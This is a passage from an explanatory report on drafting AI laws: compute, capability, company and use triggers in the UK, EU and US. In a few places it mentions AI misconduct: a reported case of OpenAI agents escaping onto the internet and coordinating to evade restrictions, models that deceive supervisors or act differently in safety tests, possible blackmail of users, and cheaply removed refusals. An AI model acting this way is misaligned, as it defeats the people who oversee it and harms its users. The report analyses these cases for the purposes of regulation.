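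In July 2026 the official text of the Act still listed the offence as prospective, meaning that ministers had not yet brought it into force. The Act's separate offences on "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people, have progressed faster. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* includes image generators in its entry on intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences in October.

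### A general image model that can do the same

The factsheet says the offence on child abuse images "will not criminalise AI developers". The section has no exemption for developers as such, but it protects them by covering only things that somebody made or adapted to produce these images. A general image model may be able to produce them too, but its developer built it to make pictures of all kinds, so it falls outside the offence until someone adapts it for that use.

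A rule that covers only systems built for a harmful use would leave out a lot. In late December 2025 Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, became able to edit pictures. Users made what Tech Policy Press calls an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls (*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*). Grok is a general assistant that people also use to write emails and look things up, so a prosecutor who had to prove that its makers built it to undress people would probably lose.

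The European Union responded with a broader test. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and delay some deadlines, but had not included a ban on such tools. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one. The resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

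A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate this material. The provider also may not do so if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, give examples of safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make such material, so an advertising agency that draws shoes with a badly protected image generator does not break it.

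Nobody designed Grok to undress people, but this test depends on whether users could reliably get it to do so and what the company had done to prevent it. The rule covers the AI system rather than the model, and under the recitals the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A company can therefore comply by adding filters to its service without changing the model.

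It is also vaguer than the British offence. Wording a request cleverly does not modify the system, but training it on thousands of new images plainly does. The difficult case is an open-weights image model with a separate filter that anyone can remove by deleting a line of code. That hardly seems a significant modification, so the publisher might have to protect the model itself, for example by removing pornography from the training data. Yet under the recitals, authorities should also consider how the provider released the system when they judge whether the provider has done enough to correct misuse, which may favour publishers who cannot recall their files. The Commission's guidelines on forbidden practices do not settle this, because they date from February 2025 and, as Latvia's central bank points out, do not cover the new bans.

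The bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They have no exemption for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The two laws suit different penalties. A court should hesitate to imprison someone for failing to install "adequate" filters, so a criminal offence needs the narrower test of purpose. A regulator that can warn a company before fining it can work with a looser standard. Neither approach works well for a large language model that might help somebody make a pathogen. A purpose test would not cover the model, because no developer intends that use, and under the looser standard the law would have to specify which safeguards are adequate against a rare and catastrophic misuse. Legislators worried about such models have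 mostly started with size as the trigger.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments, often about three-quarters of an English word, into which a program divides text. For every token in the training data, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

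6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is roughly the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published with open weights in July 2024. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the example is 3.6 times that threshold. American legislators have preferred a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the same model would reach only if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens.

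| Rule | Trigger | Status | Covers the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and output in the form of language, or of images or video made from text | In application since August 2025 | Yes |
| EU duties for systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | In application since August 2025 | Yes |
| California, SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Vetoed in September 2024 | No |
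| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |

The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the guidelines treat it as an indication that a developer can rebut. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses open-weight developers from some of these duties. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious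 incidents and protect the model from theft. The Digital Omnibus did not change these duties or postpone the Commission's power to enforce them, which began in August 2026.

SB 1047, a bill by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to submit safety plans against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

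A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but imposes lighter duties. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to the Californian law.

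### Why the count is a poor measure of danger

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case against compute triggers. They don't object to proxies in general, since the law uses them constantly, but they know of no finding that models above 10^26 FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to single out the generation of models after GPT-4.

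In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a new kind of model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better at many tasks when it had more time to reason. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model can also reason this way. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much compute. It may now solve problems it got wrong before, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the added reasoning would not affect whether a rule based on training compute applies to it.

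OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. A developer can also divide a task among hundreds of small models running in parallel, and a threshold that counts each model's training separately doesn't account for the combination.

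Training a model can take much less computation than its size suggests. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then built its well-known reasoning model, R1, on V3.

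Training is also becoming harder to define. Developers once used about 99% of training computation for the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers estimated that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, used 10 to 20%, and that this share was rising. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a statute would have to specify whether to count the computation used by another model to write training data, by a run that crashed and restarted, or by an experimental technique that achieved nothing. It would also have to specify whether everything a model does counts as training if it keeps learning after release. They expect states to answer these questions differently, and companies to arrange their accounting to stay just below the threshold.

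Lawmakers have answered some of these questions. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's guidelines count computation spent on producing synthetic data. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so somebody could make a safe open-weight model dangerous without coming near the threshold.

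As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold also covers more and more ordinary models, which is why SB 1047's sponsors added the $100 million condition. Raising the threshold would not help if the amount of computing has less and less to do with danger. A threshold can also miss smaller models that warrant coverage. To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included smaller models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a very large one (distillation), if the computing for this cost more than $5 million.

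These criticisms would rule out a ban on every model above 10^25 FLOP, but each law in the table only requires developers to test, report or publish. Testing a harmless model wastes some money but doesn't deprive anyone of the model. The EU also only presumes that a model above the line is risky. A developer can argue that its own is not, and the Commission can designate a model below the line that is as capable as those above it. Despite Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, compute also has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training the model and can't avoid the duty by declining to examine what the model can do.

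### Banning superintelligence

A rule could instead name the dangerous ability. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a forthcoming bill of this kind on 3 September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

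Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone can easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

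The definition based on human performance does not specify which humans a system is compared with, or on how many tasks. Current models translate, program and pass examinations better than most people, so a prosecutor could argue that companies already sell superintelligence under this wording. If the standard is the best expert in every field, it might be some time before any system meets it. The announcement refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence, which is a higher standard than the summary's. The bill would have to choose between these standards, because people could go to prison for violating it.

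The ability to disempower humanity is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from a system's simpler abilities, such as breaking into computers, copying itself to other machines or deceiving its supervisors, and then judge whether these would let it overthrow a government. That judgment also depends on how well governments defend themselves, so the definition may be easiest to apply after the fact.

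The sponsors have a reason to cover development as well as release. According to the announcement, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A rule that starts when the product goes on sale would not have applied, because this happened inside the company.

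### Capabilities that nobody knows about yet

A ban on developing a capability has to apply while the model is in training, when its abilities are hardest to establish. There is nothing to test on the first day, and a copy saved halfway through may fail at a task that the finished model performs easily. The developer may later improve the model further with reinforcement learning or by giving it tools. Researchers can forecast a model's average error at predicting text fairly well, but they have more difficulty forecasting when it will acquire a particular skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the relevant capabilities may be indeterminate until training ends, and perhaps after that.

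A developer could therefore break the ban and find out only from its own tests. The bill's pause would avoid this problem by stopping work in advance, but the summary does not define "advanced" development. The drafters cannot define it by the capabilities of models that do not exist yet. They would probably have to use training compute or spending, so even a capability ban needs another kind of trigger until there is a model to test.

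Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. A developer can avoid the risk of bringing itself under the law by not looking, and can then truthfully say that it knows of none. The public would learn less about the risks of the leading models, since most of what it knows about those risks comes from the developers. The incentive not to look would be stronger still under a bill that lets an agency supervise the destruction of the model and send those responsible to prison.

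Drafters can reduce the problem by making testing compulsory for every developer above a certain level of compute or spending, so that having no results is itself a violation. They can also have someone other than the developer do the testing. The bill partly does this by giving its agency the job of monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". A statute can also hold developers responsible for what they should have known, so that they don't benefit from avoiding the facts. The British image-generator offence gives no defence to a person who had cause to suspect what he possessed, and the EU's ban covers results that a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

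A developer might still run the required tests badly. It could give the model 500 tokens to think about a problem when a determined user would give it 50,000, or leave out tools that the user would add. The tests would then understate the danger, and the developer could present the result as an honest measurement. A law with a capability trigger should therefore specify the running time, tools and prompting that evaluators must allow.

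### Three bills in Congress

Other members of Congress have proposed letting a regulator judge capabilities case by case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three such proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government would examine a model and how much it could demand.

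Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. By then evaluators can test the model properly, so the regulator does not have to guess at future capabilities. But the developer may already have used the model internally for months, and approval at release comes too late to prevent accidents like the one Sanders describes.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the most direct answer to developers who avoid looking for dangers, because the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for the company to report. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would need an agreed scale for capability and repeated measurements on it during training. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long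 time given that o3-mini could match o1 within a few months.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could still block a model. Developers might have to infer what "dangerous" means from the regulator's decisions. This flexibility has some value while scientists disagree about which properties matter, but a company deciding whether to begin a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars will want clearer guidance.

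### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company. An entity rule applies to a firm because of its size or activity, such as its spending on AI research, and can then cover all of the firm's risky activities. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They call the figure illustrative and suggest a statute could count only computing costs or combine several conditions.

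They compare AI developers to banks. American law largely regulates medicines product by product, because a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous if its maker gets careless. A financial product can quickly become risky if the bank behind it is badly managed, so the law supervises the bank. An AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on filters, monitoring and security that the developer has to keep working.

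Some dangers do not come from the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret from a developer and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that detect misbehaviour. A company might own a skilful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be hazardous only in combination. Reviewing models one at a time would miss these dangers, but a rule on the company could require good security, staff vetting and controls on how it uses its own models.

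The trigger is also simple to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. This list changes more slowly than the technology, and a legislator without technical training can follow it. Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before the first training run. Small companies would be exempt.

Still, the sample text raises the same questions as the other triggers. It counts only spending on "covered" research, meaning work aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. An auditor would need to know what each project is for and roughly how capable the company expects the result to be. A cloud company that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips, rents most of them to customers and trains models on the rest would have some discretion over how much spending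 to report as covered, though a regulator could at least start from its accounts.

### What a billion-dollar line leaves out

The $1 billion line is high enough to exclude some large models. Suppose that a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The example model would need about 25 million chip-hours, or $50 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. Salaries and failed experiments would add to this, but a well-organised company could train a model above either compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion in the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that smaller firms would be left out, because this protects start-ups and lets scarce regulators concentrate on the companies that matter most. This makes sense if the most dangerous models always come from the biggest spenders, but DeepSeek's results suggest that developers who spend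 less may not be far behind.

A company's spending is a better trigger than its revenue. California reserves its strictest duties for firms with more than $500 million in revenue, so a lab that raises billions from investors and sells nothing would escape them even while training the most powerful model in the world. A spending threshold would cover that lab as soon as it began spending heavily.

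The Californian law also shows that legislators can combine triggers. It identifies models by training compute and large developers by revenue, then regulates partly how those companies behave, requiring them to publish a safety plan and protecting employees who report dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a similar combination, in which a model brings its developer under a law that then covers all of the developer's risky activities. The drawback of combining triggers is that a company below any one of the required thresholds escapes the law. If a statute instead covers companies that exceed *either* threshold, fewer escape but more harmless ones have to comply.

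The largest gap in coverage is specialised models. A laboratory of twenty people might train a model on the genomes of viruses to design vaccines, with a budget of a few million dollars and far less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would exclude the model however much it cost, because it does not perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. President Biden's executive order on AI, of October 2023, partly addressed this problem. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold of this kind is still only a proxy for danger, but it takes account of the type of training data as well as the amount of compute, and a laboratory can check both before training starts.

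## Writing a rule on uses of AI: what to forbid and whom to bind

A use rule needs no threshold for computing power or spending, since fraud is a crime whether the swindler uses a chatbot or a telephone. But its drafter has to decide which acts or settings it covers, and whether it binds the person who does the harm, the organisation that deploys the system, or the company that sold it.

### The case for use rules

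Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology, not how it is built. Anyone who murders with a hammer is guilty of murder, but legislators have not written a special code for making hammers. Nor did they regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email. But cars, aircraft and medicines must meet safety standards before companies can sell them. The comparison with hammers and the internet applies to AI only to the extent that the harm depends on who uses the system.

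Perault also argues that existing law prohibits most harmful conduct, with no exception for AI, so governments should train prosecutors, help agencies share information, and pass new laws only where there is evidence of a risk. This claim about existing law holds for fraud and hiring discrimination, but it failed for faked nude pictures of adults, because the United States had no general federal crime of publishing them until 2025. It is also doubtful for an AI agent that breaks into a computer while carrying out a lawful instruction, since hacking laws generally require that a person intended to break in.

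The essay's remaining argument is that rules on development favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in this argument because it is a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on whom it covers. New York's RAISE Act has a revenue threshold that excludes almost every start-up. The argument is stronger against the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, which have no revenue condition. But rules on use can burden start-ups too, because many of them are deployers.

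Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which isn't part of the request, so a model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write similar legitimate ones too. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

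Rule writers can also test this argument for each misuse by asking whether the information available to the model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones. If it doesn't, a rule on the model will either miss the misuse or block honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person consented. They also say the argument is weaker for accidents and bias than for misuse.

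Models now have access to more context than they did when the essay came out. An agent that builds a fake bank website and then emails the link to customers handles both parts of the fraud, although a careful criminal could give each part to a different agent. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. That is right, but it leaves legislators to decide case by case where a measure belongs.

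### Punishing an act or assessing a use

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people who favour "regulating uses" may have different laws in mind. A legislature can punish a harmful act after somebody commits it, under general law or a new offence. Or it can require every organisation that uses AI for some purpose, such as hiring, to assess and document the risks beforehand, even if it never harms anyone. Perault wants governments to punish harmful acts, but many of the laws that people call use-based require assessments.

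The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is a photograph or a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The offence does not cover the company that made the image generator, or someone who makes a fake and shows it to no one. The law also avoids the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a court can ask the victim whether they consented.

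An offence like this places almost no burden on honest users, but it applies only after the harm, and only if somebody notices. A woman who finds a fake of herself online knows she has been wronged, but an applicant rejected by a program because of her age may never learn that a program read her application. Even if she does, a single rejection proves little. A pattern of discrimination shows only across thousands of decisions, and the employer holds the records. For harms of this kind, there is a good case for requiring the employer to look for such a pattern before anyone complains.

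Ball accepts that some uses should be assessed beforehand, but objects to relying on such assessments widely. Companies already have reason to take care because they can be sued or fined, and more paperwork does not help them work out how to deploy AI responsibly. He would rather regulators set objective, quantitative standards. For example, a regulator could limit how far a lending program's error rates may differ between men and women. A bank could test whether it met that limit, but if it were told only to "assess the risk of bias", it would have to guess what result was acceptable.

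### Practices that the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act bans some practices and requires assessments for others. Article 5 contains the bans, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025. Among other things, it forbids using AI to manipulate people, or to exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It also forbids using AI to predict from a personality profile alone whether somebody will commit a crime, or to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The bans on sexual images were added this month. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

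Several of the bans depend on the setting. A call centre may not use software to infer its employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use the same software on its customers, but the Act treats that use as high-risk.

Article 5 also binds different parties for different uses. It forbids both selling and using a system for emotion recognition at work. For live face recognition in public places, it forbids only the use, and only for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A company can therefore sell the software lawfully, and the police force is responsible for staying within the exceptions.

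A different rule will apply when officers use face recognition to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. Under Article 26, they will usually have to ask a judge, or another authority whose decisions are binding, for permission within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The software may be the same as in a live search, but there is time for someone to check when the footage is recorded.

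### High-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists legal but regulated uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. AI can also be high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to check a product, such as a lift or a medical device, and the AI is that product or a safety component of it.

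The provider classifies its own system. Suppose that a company sells software to recruiters. It first checks whether the intended purpose is on the list, and recruitment is. It then looks at the exemptions in Article 6, which cover systems that pose no significant risk. A system may qualify if it

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
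- looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement; or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify for an exemption. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a program that ranks applicants by predicted performance cannot qualify, even if a manager makes the final choice. A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and must register the system.

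A chatbot's intended purpose is harder to determine. The Commission was due to issue guidelines on classification by February 2026, and it published a draft in May. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft requires the provider of a general-purpose system to describe the system's uses so that each can be classified separately. A disclaimer does not help the provider if customers are realistically going to use the system for something high-risk.

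The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and confirm that it meets the requirements before selling it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this last check itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it.

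The deployer has fewer duties. An employer that uses the ranking program must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person with real authority oversee it, and check that any data the employer controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the program's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the program. If it has reason to think the program is dangerous even when used as instructed, the employer must suspend its use and alert the provider and the regulator. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start.

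These duties can fall on the wrong firm. Suppose a company with ten employees has no recruitment software and asks a general chatbot to rank 200 applications. Under Article 25, anyone who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally share documentation and technical access. But the article, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, excuses the original provider from sharing these if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the chatbot's terms might therefore leave the ten-person company responsible for documenting a system it did not build and cannot inspect. It is unclear how this fits with the draft guidelines' position on disclaimers.

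The high-risk rules have not yet started to apply, because the Omnibus postponed them.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 5, bans on sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

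The Omnibus explains that the technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up the authorities, and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A company that sells its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years, although public authorities must have systems that comply by August 2030.

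### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in 2024. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems and required annual impact assessments. But in May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new law.

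Colorado's new law applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, for example on a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

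The replacement relies more on the people affected by the decisions. According to the Taiwanese news service SUN Media (2026), a company must tell people before it uses the technology to make such a decision. If the result goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. This helps a tenant rejected by a landlord because of somebody else's unpaid debt. It does much less about a scoring program that is slightly unfair to thousands of people, because each of them sees only one decision.

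Which uses the rule covers now depends largely on what counts as material influence. If a landlord's software ranks 50 applicants and he reads only the first ten files, the ranking has plainly influenced who gets the flat. The influence is less clear if he reads all 50 and glances at the scores. In August the attorney general's office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold. A low threshold would cover the second case and many trivial uses, while a high one would encourage companies to claim that a person made every decision.

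Neither side is happy with the result. The privacy group EPIC complains that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such technology, and that individuals cannot sue. The US Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that companies must comply from 1 January 2027, only shortly after the final rules appear. It wants companies to have at least twelve months. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that the Chamber says does not bind future decisions. The Chamber also complains that nobody has estimated what the rules will cost.

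*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a lawsuit by xAI might delay Colorado's law. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still advised companies to prepare for 1 January. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law.

### A job advertisement in Texas

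Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users of AI. It covered any AI system whose decisions could materially affect whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets a job, banking, insurance, healthcare or similar services. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how far this might have reached with the example of a small business that advertises a job on a social network. The network's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and somebody who never sees it cannot apply. The bill defined a decision as anything with a material effect on access to employment, so the business would arguably have used AI to make an employment decision and would have had to give the state an impact assessment. It might also have needed one for asking a chatbot to help draft the job description.

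The example has a flaw, because HB 1709 exempted companies that count as small businesses under federal rules. In many industries, a firm with several hundred employees still qualifies. A hospital group with 5,000 staff would not, so it could have had to complete the paperwork for every nursing job it advertised. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a sensible judge might have rejected this reading, but companies don't like to depend on a judge to do so.

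The worry behind the bill is reasonable, because an algorithm that shows a warehouse job mainly to men affects who gets it. But the network chooses the audience, and the hospital group cannot see how. The EU AI Act lists placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use and puts most of its duties on providers, which here means the company that supplies the targeting system. A drafter should either cover this harm in a similar way or limit the deployer's duty to the decision to hire.

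Texas legislators stopped considering HB 1709 in March 2025, although at least a dozen states had seen bills built on the same framework. Texas later enacted a narrower law, which took effect in January 2026 and mainly forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. The state therefore moved from assessing uses towards punishing acts. Because the law requires proof of intent, it places little burden on honest companies, but it will rarely apply to an employer whose software discriminates by accident.

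### Ten thousand frauds in a day

Punishing acts becomes harder when AI multiplies them. Ball imagines AI agents that carry out 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a pure use rule, the police would have to respond to each one, while the developer whose model made them possible might not have to change anything. If this happened every day and each case took a detective ten hours, the police would need 12,500 detectives working eight-hour days to keep up.

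The arithmetic is somewhat exaggerated, since one gang could be behind all 10,000 frauds and a single set of arrests might stop them. But the gang may be abroad, and others can copy its methods. If the developer could block nine attempts in ten, the police would still have 1,000 cases a day, but one company's work would have spared them the other 9,000. Ball concludes that punishing offenders should remain the main response to crimes committed with AI, but that developers should bear some responsibility for preventing large-scale harm.

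Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences outside the model. Email filters and lists of known malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, whether or not its weights are open, to monitor for misuse and report it. Monitoring is easier than teaching the model to refuse. A single request for a polite payment reminder looks innocent, but a host can see that the same account has asked for 900 of them in the names of 40 different banks, which is information a model answering one request doesn't have. The duty would not help if a phishing gang ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

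### New uses and small firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can foresee how people will use general-purpose models, which may open up new kinds of commercial and scientific activity. This is a serious problem for a list of uses such as Annex III, although the Commission can add more without a new act of parliament. It matters less for an offence such as fraud. The law defines fraud by deception and loss, so it also covers new methods of deception.

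Rules on models have a similar weakness. An op-ed in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who certifies a model before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. It recommends continuously evaluating systems in real use instead. Article 26 gives deployers a duty to monitor, which is a modest version of this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule about the proper way to use a technology locks today's assumptions into law. For example, a duty to have a person review every automated decision makes sense while people catch mistakes that software misses. If software became the better reviewer, the duty could make decisions worse.

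The burden on ordinary companies is easier to see. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many firms assume an organisational chart shows that they have human oversight. To satisfy Article 26, they would need a named reviewer, a record of what that person may decide, a list of events that require intervention, and evidence of what happened when the system went wrong. A bank has staff for this, but a company whose only personnel manager also runs the payroll may decide not to use the system.

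Such decisions matter when they are repeated across an economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Jeffrey Ding, who finds that countries gain from a general-purpose technology largely by spreading it widely. If every new use needs an assessment, senior managers will tend to take over the decisions, and employees will have less freedom to try good ideas. The EU has made some concessions to smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation and quality management, but these mostly help providers. It has promised deployers a questionnaire template for assessing fundamental rights, but only some deployers need to do that assessment.

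### Dangers that the user cannot see

Use rules are weakest where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. If training produces a model that deceives people, its users generally can't detect or correct this, and may be its victims. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, it makes little sense to regulate users when the worry is that an AI system might blackmail them. Human oversight doesn't help much either. A manager who checks a ranking of job applicants might notice an absurd result, but could not tell that the model had behaved differently in its safety tests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer this objection, since their essay is mainly about misuse.

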